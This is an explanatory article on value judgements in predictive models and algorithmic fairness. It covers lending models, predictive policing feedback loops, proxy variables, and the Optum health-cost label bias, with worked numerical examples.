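# Value judgements in the data, labels and objectives of algorithmic models, and whether formal methods can secure fairness

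## What do people decide before a model learns anything?

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something nobody yet knows about them, such as whether they will repay a loan. Lenders use these estimates to approve applications, doctors to support diagnoses, and child-protection agencies to choose which families a social worker should visit. In most modern systems, developers give a file of past cases to a learning algorithm, a general procedure for finding patterns in data, and the algorithm produces the model, so nobody writes the formula by hand. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies when decisions based on such models are unjust and whether mathematics can help prevent it. Many of its disputes stem from choices people made before the learning algorithm ran.

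Lending is a convenient example because lenders have long used statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes the older practice, in which loan officers relied on their experience and their own sense of risk to judge each applicant. By the 1970s most national lenders in the United States used statistical scores. Suppose a lender now wants its own model for personal loans.

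### The steps of building a loan model

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argued that machine-learning systems carry values much as human decisions do, because the people who build them have to make trade-offs. Biddle's main case was software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, but Biddle located the trade-offs at six stages that fit lending just as well: the framing of the problem, the data, the balance between accuracy and explainability, the conception of fairness, the form of the output, and the degree of openness once the system is in use.

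People first frame the problem by choosing a target, which is the quality the model will predict, and deciding how to use the predictions. The lender wants "good customers", but a learning algorithm needs a more definite target. A good customer could be someone who repays on time or someone who earns the lender a profit. These can be different people, because a borrower who often pays late may be quite profitable once late fees are counted. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) discusses a similar case, in which a university wants to predict "student success". Success could mean grades, later salary or the respect of fellow students, and each choice favours different students. The use matters as much as the target. Predicting low grades harms students if the university then refuses them places, but helps them if it offers them tutoring. A lender must likewise decide whether to respond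 to a high estimate of risk by refusing the loan, charging more for it or offering a smaller one.

The lender then needs data, which is one stage on Biddle's map but involves several decisions. Someone chooses whose records to use and from which years. The lender knows how loans turned out only for people who received them, so the records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

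Someone also chooses the inputs, the facts about each person that the model will use. The credit records in the Federal Reserve's study came with 312 summary variables, such as the age of a person's oldest account. TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies, had created these variables for its own needs and those of its customers. They contain no information on race or sex, but they include only what TransUnion thought worth computing. A model builder who relies on them adopts that judgement, probably without noticing.

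The label is the recorded value that stands for the target in the training data, and it is the only information about the target that the learning algorithm receives. Here the target is repayment, so somebody has to write a rule for when a past borrower failed to repay. The rule might count anyone who fell 90 days behind, anyone who missed a single payment, or only those whose debt the lender finally wrote off. A borrower who missed three months of payments after an operation and then repaid in full is a defaulter under the 90-day rule but a good customer under the write-off rule.

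Next the developers set the objective, the quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. When it counts errors, it is called the loss function. The algorithm starts with arbitrary numerical weights on the inputs, computes an estimate for each past borrower, compares the estimates with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It repeats this until further adjustment hardly helps. These steps are mechanical, but a person decided how much each kind of mistake adds to the loss. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, points out that Biddle's six stages leave this choice out. The omission matters because the objective determines which of many possible models training will produce.

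Two of Biddle's stages come at about this point. A lender may prefer a short table of points that a rejected applicant can follow to a more accurate model that nobody can explain. It may also require the model to meet a fairness criterion, which is a mathematical condition on the model's scores or decisions. Several such criteria exist, and they often conflict. Developers can write the criterion into the objective or check the finished model against it. Either way, they usually test the model on past cases kept out of training, and somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough.

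Choosing the model's output also means deciding how much the staff will see. The model might return a probability of default, a band from A to E, or just a yes or no. If it returns a probability, the lender needs a threshold above which it flags an applicant as too risky.

The last step is deployment, where Biddle's concern is secrecy. Biddle examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of a proprietary risk score in criminal sentencing. A lender likewise decides what to tell the people it turns down. It also decides how far its staff may depart from the score. The Federal Reserve warned that unequal treatment can return if employees override the score for some applicants and not for others.

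### Value-laden choices, errors and statistical bias

Some of these decisions rest entirely or almost entirely on evidence. A developer who drops an input because it doesn't improve predictions has an epistemic reason, meaning one that concerns finding the truth. Moral, social, political and practical reasons are non-epistemic. A choice is value-laden if its reasons include moral, social or political values as well as evidence.

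Defining "value-laden" through reasons keeps the idea from becoming trivial. Sterkenburg, who takes this approach from the philosopher Zina Ward, notes that almost any choice in machine learning is partly caused by values and affects something people care about. If that were enough to make a choice value-laden, the term would apply to nearly all of them. The reasons for a choice can be motivating or justifying. A manager might set a strict loan threshold to protect an annual bonus, and defend it by saying that loans people cannot repay ruin them. The bonus is the manager's motivating reason, while the harm to borrowers is a justifying reason, which counts in favour of the choice whoever makes it. Someone investigating whether a threshold is value-laden may have to ask about both.

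Calling a choice value-laden does not mean it is wrong. If a programmer swaps the columns for income and debt, the model will misjudge people, and everyone involved will agree that the mistake should be fixed. Pointing out that a lender counts 90 days' arrears as default does not lead to the same agreement, since the software may be working exactly as its builders intended.

Fazelpour and Danks use "bias" neutrally, to mean a systematic departure from some standard, which can be statistical or moral. A claim that a model is biased is therefore incomplete until the speaker names the standard. A model that puts everyone's chance of default five percentage points too high is statistically biased, but it might not be unfair to any particular group. A model that closely matches the historical record can still be morally biased, since the record reflects years in which some people had worse jobs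 or loan terms because of their race. Moving its predictions away from that record would add statistical bias but might remove some of the moral bias.

People make these choices in practice, but whether they could avoid them in principle is a separate question. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that values enter the design of the learning algorithm itself.

### Where unfairness comes from

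In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave a narrower definition of bias, under which a computer system is biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. This excludes a random glitch that denies one applicant a loan, which isn't systematic, and a consistent refusal to lend to people who have no means of repaying, which isn't unfair. They then sorted cases of bias by origin.

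Pre-existing bias comes from society and exists before the system does. Suppose that a lender's loan officers in the 1990s turned down women who ran small businesses more readily than men with the same accounts. If the lender trains a model to imitate those decisions, the model will reproduce the pattern.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers represent human affairs in it. If software cannot accept an empty field, for example, a programmer might fill every missing credit history with a zero. Recent immigrants, who have had no time to build a history in the country, would then receive the same scores as people with very bad histories, even if nobody involved was prejudiced against immigrants.

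Emergent bias appears only after a model is in use, when the population or its circumstances change. A lender might build a model that treats irregular income as a sign of trouble, at a time when nearly all its applicants draw a monthly salary. Fifteen years later, many applicants might be freelancers with uneven but adequate earnings, and the model would give them lower scores. An audit before launch could not have found this unfairness because it did not yet exist. An auditor can use Biddle's stages to identify which decisions to examine, but Friedman and Nissenbaum's division shows why someone has to examine them again later.

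### Counting the mistakes

Analysts use a confusion matrix, a table that compares a model's predictions with what happened, to see whom the model's mistakes affect. Suppose the lender tests its model on 100 past borrowers whose loans have ended. The model flags everyone who scores above a chosen threshold, meaning it would have refused them.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as too risky | 15 | 10 | 25 |
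| Not flagged | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model predicts default, so a "positive" here is bad news for the applicant. Twenty of the 100 defaulted, so the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 20%.

The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. The model flagged 10 of the 80 people who repaid, so the rate is 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome whom the model misses. It missed 5 of the 20 defaulters, so this rate is 25%.

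The definition of the false positive rate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the wrong total, which is an easy mistake to make. It divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number flagged, which in the table would give 10/25, or 40%. That figure is useful to a loan officer who wants to know how often flags are wrong, but an applicant who would in fact repay wants to know the risk of being refused, which is the false positive rate, 12.5%.

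Suppose the lender now lowers the threshold and flags 40 people instead of 25, including 18 of the 20 defaulters and 22 of the 80 who repaid. The false negative rate falls from 25% to 10%, and the false positive rate rises from 12.5% to 27.5%. The model's weights and scores are unchanged. The lender avoids three more bad loans and refuses twelve more people who would have repaid. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much a default harms the lender and how much a refusal harms the applicant, which the table does not show.

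### The case that models are neutral

The opposing view, that a model is neutral because it applies the same rule to everyone, has a good deal of common sense behind it. The Federal Reserve set out much of the case for it in 2007. Loan officers differ in experience and judgement, so two officers at the same bank could give different answers to applicants with the same finances. A scoring model gives those applicants the same answer. Its builders aim to use only factors with a proven relationship to repayment, and the law bars them from using race, sex and national origin. The Federal Reserve concluded that scoring promotes "consistency and objectivity" and may reduce the chance that such traits influence a decision. It also found that people with lower scores did default more often, and that the spread of scoring had raised the share of applications that lenders approve.

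Fazelpour and Danks dispute a more philosophical version of this view, which they call the neutrality thesis. It holds that an algorithm is a mathematical object and has no values. They illustrate the thesis with a hammer, which someone can use in a biased way but which nobody would call biased. They reject it because developers nearly always tune an algorithm to succeed by some measure, and choosing that measure already ranks some results above others. They concede, however, that even a biased algorithm can be better than the human practice it replaces.

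American law has long had terms for the disagreement. *Disparate treatment* means treating similar applicants differently because of a trait such as race. *Disparate impact* means applying one practice to everybody when it has a discriminatory effect and no sufficient business justification. Someone who thinks a uniform rule is neutral will worry mainly about disparate treatment. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer lending regulator, dropped disparate impact from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). According to the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, the new rule took effect on July 21, and in it the Bureau asserts that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The matter is still in court. On October 29, Rouzer (2026),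 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a further suit by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations.

The evidence for consistency is strong, but there is much less evidence that it helped the people whom the old system had served badly. When the Federal Reserve compared household surveys from 1983 and 2004, it found no clear sign that scoring had especially benefited groups with historically little access to credit. Some gaps between groups had widened, though much else in the economy had also changed. Lenders must also choose which rule to apply consistently. One might count a single missed payment as default, while another counts only debts it has written off. Even if each lender treats every applicant exactly alike, a borrower who fell behind after an operation might get a loan from one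 and not from the other.

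## How do decisions about data collection carry prejudice into a model?

A learning algorithm learns about people only from the records that developers give it. Those records can mislead because they leave some people out, because they come from watching one group more closely than another, or because an input such as a postcode carries information about race. Once a model is in use, its predictions also affect which records people collect next.

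### Who gets into the data

A university might measure its students' needs with a survey handed out at the counselling service. Students who rarely go there will hardly appear in the data, as Fazelpour and Danks point out, so a model built on the survey will probably do worse for them.

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems did worse on women than on men, worse on darker skin than on lighter skin, and especially badly on dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru blamed training data with too few women and too few darker-skinned people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this gap has since shrunk, though similar ones turn up elsewhere. It also describes a second explanation. Developers had used photographs of celebrities, and famous women wear more make-up than other women, so the software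 treated make-up as a sign of being female, which adding more famous women would not have corrected.

People who ask for "representative" data may want a sample that mirrors the population, or one that contains enough people from every group for the model to be equally reliable for all of them. Suppose a lender has records on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 200 belong to an ethnic minority that makes up 2% of the country. The sample mirrors the population. But if a fifth of each group defaulted, the 95% margin of error on the default rate is about 0.8 percentage points for the majority and 5.5 for the minority. To estimate both rates equally well, the lender would need as many borrowers from the minority as from the majority, and its data would then no longer mirror the population.

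### How closely somebody looks

Large samples can also mislead. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have the same number of offenders, while the police patrol one group's streets more heavily.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 | 200 |
| Share of offenders the police detect | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded offenders | 50 | 100 |
| Recorded rate | 5% | 10% |

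A model trained on these records will rate people in group B as twice as risky, although 20% of each group offended. Ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake, because the cases developers hold back for testing come from the same records. Anyone who knew the detection rates could correct for them, since 50 divided by 0.25 and 100 divided by 0.5 both give 200. However, police records don't include the offences the police missed.

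Here, a police record is a *proxy label*, which stands in for the target but measures something else, just as medical costs can stand in for a patient's need for care. The same problem can arise whenever an institution trains a model on the results of its own checks, as Amsterdam did with past welfare investigations.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid of Oakland, California, to see what the police had missed. They combined a computer-generated population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey on drug use. Drug use appeared to be fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

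Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software for deciding where to patrol. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and it assumes that a crime makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake makes further shocks more likely. For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which map squares it would have flagged for patrol. Black residents would have experienced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

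PredPol replied that it did not use drug offences or arrests to make its predictions. This is a serious objection, because victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police at the scene only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). But victims don't report evenly either. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites American figures for 2018 in which victims reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

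To see how such differences affect predictions, Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents, which asked whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. Training the model only on victims' reports shifted its predicted hot spots from districts with a lot of crime but few reports to districts where victims reported more. People in the districts with few reports would get too little protection, which is a different harm from the one in Oakland. Whom this will affect is also hard to guess in advance. Akpinar and colleagues cite research by Xie and Lauritsen in which victims reported 44% of assaults between Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

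### How a model shapes its next data

Police add to crime records every day, and when a model chooses where officers go, it also influences what they find. Lum and Isaac simulated this feedback loop by assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and feeding those extra crimes into the next days' predictions. The predicted crime rate in the targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

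Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled these loops mathematically as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crime in district A and black balls for recorded crime in district B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

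Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. If A's share of the balls is *x*, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)).

This comes to 47.6% when *x* is 50%, and 37.7% when *x* is 40%. The result is always a little below A's current share, so the share tends to fall, and the officer visits A less and has fewer chances to find crime there. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to B, although B has barely more crime. If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the urn settles at a random mixture that depends on the balls it started with, so the police never learn that the districts are alike.

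They also ran the urn model on the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 57% of the patrols, but it received all of them in the model. Including residents' reports reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The department can correct the data fairly simply. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, so the urn settles at the right proportions. PredPol's software needs no changes, because the department filters only the input data.

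But the proof assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. Suppose groups A and B from the table live in separate districts, and officers still detect 25% of offences in A's district and 50% in B's. The corrected urn would send a third of the patrols to A's district and two thirds to B's, even though both have the same amount of crime. The correction stops the original error from growing but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may fail if this assumption is false.

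Field evidence is more mixed than the simulations. In a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, officers received a patrol map each day from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. Arrests in the marked areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime stayed level or fell. The algorithm used reported burglary and vehicle crime, so the trial is good evidence against the idea that any such software will make arrests more biased than they already are. It is weaker evidence that the arrests were fair because, as Brantingham and colleagues say, it cannot show whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. Akpinar and colleagues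 describe the trial's researchers as affiliated with PredPol.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large American jurisdiction that changed the list of crimes behind its PredPol maps in November 2019. The software kept computing the old maps without showing them to officers, so Jabri had a set of similar areas that patrols no longer targeted. Police presence reduced serious property and violent crime, but it widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and in traffic incidents. A feedback loop based on burglary reports may therefore weaken, because patrols deter burglars, while one based on traffic offences may grow, because officers who are present notice more of them.

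The older practice of sending officers to recent crime hot spots also has feedback problems. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared it with PredPol's algorithm over 300 simulated days of policing in Baltimore. PredPol's algorithm was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. It drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when given records of aggravated assault, but towards White ones in most scenarios when given records of all crimes. The simulation treats the city's crime database as complete, which it isn't, so the neighbourhoods it picks out may be wrong. Even so, the choice of which crimes to include was enough to reverse the direction of the bias.

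### Why deleting race or sex fails

PredPol did not use data on race, which the company said "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems (The Markup, 2021). The Oakland results suggest that leaving out race does not eliminate that possibility.

A hypothetical lender's records show default rates of 20% for Black borrowers and 10% for white borrowers, wherever they live. The developers delete race and keep the postcode. In the north of the city, 800 of 1,000 applicants are Black, and in the south 100 of 1,000 are. The model will estimate a default rate of 18% for the north and 11% for the south. If the lender refuses anyone above 15%, it refuses everyone from the north, and so 89% of all Black applicants and 18% of white ones. A model with many inputs can often separate the groups more sharply. Deleting race also makes the disparity harder to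 discover, because an auditor who doesn't know the applicants' race cannot compare refusal rates.

The postcode is a *proxy feature*, an input that carries information about a protected group. A protected group is defined by a trait, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts as a basis for treating people differently. Most inputs carry at least a little such information, so a lender that dropped all of those would have hardly any left. People disagree about which inputs to treat as if they were the protected trait itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four accounts.

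The simplest way to identify a proxy is to look for a strong correlation. Nearly all graduates of American women's colleges are women, so a hiring model that marks those graduates down would seem to be using a proxy for sex. But most women did not attend these colleges, and it is unclear whether a proxy for sex must also be something that most women share. In *Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex even though almost all veterans were men, partly because the non-veterans included both men and women.

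By another definition, an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* because it correlates with the protected trait. The postcode in the lending example meets this definition, because I made default depend on race alone.

 
Real postcodes usually fail it, because they also reflect income and wealth, which matter for repayment whatever a person's race.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman asks instead why the input picks out the people it does. Postcodes track race in American cities partly because of past housing discrimination, so her explanatory account counts them as a proxy. This fits the common reaction to postcodes better than the statistical accounts do, but it is hard to limit, because past discrimination also helps to explain differences in income, which a lender can hardly ignore.

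The remaining account, based on intention, treats an input as a proxy when someone uses it in order to select for or against a group. The Court also relied on this idea in *Feeney*, where it saw no evidence that Massachusetts had favoured veterans in order to keep women out of its civil service. The account works less well for machine learning, because an algorithm may pick up a pattern that no developer has noticed. A computer can check how strongly an input correlates with race, but not why the correlation exists or what a manager intended, so someone has to look beyond the data to apply either Hellman's account or the intention account.

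### Accurate data about an unjust world

The average Black American has less wealth and a lower income than the average white American. A bank's model can therefore score Black applicants lower on average even if every record is correct and the model makes no mistake about their finances.

Hellman argues that a bank may wrong a poor applicant by refusing a loan because of their poverty. If earlier discrimination explains that poverty, the refusal carries the injustice into a new part of the applicant's life. Hellman calls this compounding injustice, and holds that anyone dealing with victims of injustice has a moral reason to avoid it. Other reasons can outweigh this one: a loan that the borrower cannot repay may leave them worse off, for example, and the bank has to stay solvent.

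Benjamin Eidelson, another legal scholar, objects to such decisions because of their consequences. He argues that when wealth and poverty follow racial lines, the pattern itself does harm, and that banks should care whether their models prolong it. This concern would extend to a racial gap that arose without any injustice. Under Hellman's argument, by contrast, someone who lost a career to a wrongful conviction has a claim even if no racial pattern is involved.

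Neither argument is specific to algorithms, since a loan officer with a paper file can also compound injustice. The Encyclopedia accepts this, but adds that machine learning may compound injustice on a larger scale and may find patterns that earlier methods missed. The same models can also make the effects of past injustice easier to see.

### Would better data solve the problem?

Better data can sometimes reduce the prejudice in a model. If a face-analysis system has seen too few dark-skinned women, developers can collect more photographs of them. Developers of criminal risk scores can use arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, since researchers think policing habits distort those records less. Yalta and Yalta (2026) note in *Smart Data Portfolios* that rules such as the European Union's AI Act increasingly require institutions to justify the quality and representativeness of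 their training data. They add that good documentation does not make different kinds of data equally fair.

Uneven observation is harder to repair because it takes a second source to show what the first one missed. Bogotá has a victim survey that covers each of its 19 urban districts, but such detail is rare. The American equivalent gives results for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, which is too coarse to correct a map of one city. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) takes a more modest approach and compares an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. This can show an auditor where the records look odd, but not how much crime is missing from them.

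Lum, answering critics in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, pointed out that even representative crime data will become unrepresentative once a model trained on them starts to direct patrols. Improving the data can also have drawbacks. The police could make the records of groups A and B comparable by detecting half of the offenders in both, but that would mean catching 50 more people in group A. They could instead patrol group B less and leave 50 more of its offenders undetected. Both options would give the model the same recorded rate for each group, but they would affect the people living there very differently.

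Collecting more accurate data does least to reduce prejudice when the existing records are already correct. A bank with perfect information about its applicants' incomes would predict default better, but its predictions would still reflect any effects of past discrimination on those incomes.

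## Who decides what the model should count as the right answer?

A bank can find out whether a borrower repaid a loan once someone has decided what counts as repayment. Many other targets are harder to record, such as how much care a patient needs or how good a teacher is. Developers who want to predict these have no definitive record to use, so they have to use other recorded data or pay people to make the judgement. Whatever they choose becomes the label, even if it matches the target badly.

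### Testing a label against its target

Social scientists have the same difficulty with intelligence and social class, which nobody can observe directly, and they have worked out ways to test their measures. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommended these tests to people who build predictive models. The basic idea is that

recorded value = true value + error.

Random errors tend to cancel out, so the average of many readings with a good ruler will be close to a person's height. But on dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would give a precise figure that is still too high, and it would overstate the height difference between men and women.

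A measure is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach apply this to software that many American school districts use to score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a respected New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was probably measuring something else as well.

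A measure is *valid* if it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven kinds.

| Kind of validity | What to ask about a teacher's score |
|---|---|
| Face | Does it look plausible? |
| Content | Does it cover everything that makes a teacher effective, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that people have good reason to trust? |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something different, such as the pupils' family income? |
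| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in computing it? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about good teaching? |
| Consequential | What happens to teachers and pupils when officials act on it? |

The teacher scores do badly on several of these. Sarah Wysocki got a low score although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought she was excellent. Teachers at schools with more poor or non-white pupils consistently scored lower. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these scores reflect the pupils' disadvantages than that they are accurate because better teachers avoid those schools. Districts used the scores to decide who kept their jobs, and some teachers responded by teaching to the test.

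None of these tests has a pass mark, and some can mislead. Two criminal risk scores trained on arrest records will probably agree, because both leave out the crimes that never led to an arrest. Consequential validity also depends on what kind of world people want, so evidence alone cannot settle it. Still, these tests can help people judge whether the label was a good choice, which the usual check on held-back cases cannot do.

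### A health score trained on cost

Many American health systems run "care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores from one widely used product together with its inputs, its objective and the patients' later health records, data that outsiders rarely get. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified the developer as Optum.

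The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. The software computed each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

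Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure, and higher blood pressure and cholesterol, than White patients with the same scores.

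To estimate how many places this affected, they simulated a score without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The gap arose because the software predicted cost. Its label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year, which the developers used as a proxy for need. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis.

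Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why, but they point to research on several possible causes. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work even if they have insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system for historical reasons, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

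If two patients are equally ill but one costs $1,800 less because they have trouble getting to appointments, even a model that predicted costs perfectly would rank that patient lower. Black patients were considerably sicker and cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540, so comparing the raw averages would not have revealed the problem.

An auditor's verdict on the score would have depended on which outcome they compared it with. The score was well calibrated for cost, which was the label, meaning that a given score went with roughly the same spending for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The same check against illness would have shown that the score was badly calibrated.

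### Three labels for the same patients

There were reasons to choose cost. One purpose of these programmes is to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used products, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Someone could therefore argue for predicting only avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays, or for predicting illness directly.

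Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model on each label, using the same method each time and excluding race. The table shows what share of each outcome the top-scoring 3% of patients accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
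| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting its own label, but all three do reasonably well on the others. The racial make-up of the top group varies much more. Changing the label from total costs to chronic illnesses nearly doubles the share of Black patients in that group.

None of the models comes close to the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used the number of illnesses each patient really had, which a model can only predict, and it only swapped White patients for Black ones. Its result is a better measure of how large the gap was than of what a new label would achieve.

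Optum told Nature that the study's conclusion was "misleading", because the cost model was only one of several things meant to guide enrolment and the doctor's expertise was the most important. The objection is reasonable, and the hospital's data allow a partial answer. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors seem to have corrected only a little of the bias.

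Optum nevertheless repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the software's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Both figures count only diagnosed illnesses, so they miss any that a doctor has not seen.

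### Label choice in health care since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, telling it to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) lists similar problems that some of the same researchers found while working with hospitals, insurers and government agencies. Some clinics want to predict which patients will choose to miss an appointment, but train their software on all missed appointments, including those of people who had no way of getting there. Emergency departments rank patients partly by how many resources they are likely to use, which varies with race and insurance even when cases are equally urgent. The researchers' Brookings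 article, *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, reports bias in a wide range of algorithms, nearly all of it caused by biased proxies. The sample is probably not representative, since many of the organisations had come to the researchers for help. Obermeyer also discloses fees from insurers.

Other products may not have this bias. Milliman, which sells scoring models to the health industry, tested two of its own for racial bias, using the definition from the Optum study, and found no sign of it.

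Doctors' diagnoses can also be poor labels. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, 2023) considers a diabetes risk model trained to predict whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a patient with the disease. People who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed, so the model underestimates everyone's risk, especially that of Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

Among American hospitals that had adopted machine learning, the share that assessed their models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. These figures don't show which outcome the hospitals checked the models against. A hospital that compared Optum's original score with later costs would have assessed it for bias and passed it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While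 Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly measured label is harder to detect than other kinds.

If developers can't get a better label, they may be able to reduce the damage by using fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that an input can improve predictions of a proxy label while making predictions of the target worse. For a simple model, this is guaranteed if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input is positively related to the label but negatively related to the target, or the reverse. Past spending may be such an input, because among patients with similar recorded illnesses it may reflect access to care more than need.

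Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial version of the Optum study's data, which the study's researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. But deciding which inputs to drop requires some idea of how they relate to the true target, which usually nobody has recorded.

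### When people supply the labels

Websites that want to filter abusive comments have no existing record, such as an insurance claim, to train a model on, so they pay people, called annotators, to mark which comments are offensive. Jacobs and Wallach left agreement between raters out of their framework because they thought it mattered less for quantitative methods. It matters a great deal for labels like these because the annotators' answers are the only record of which comments are offensive.

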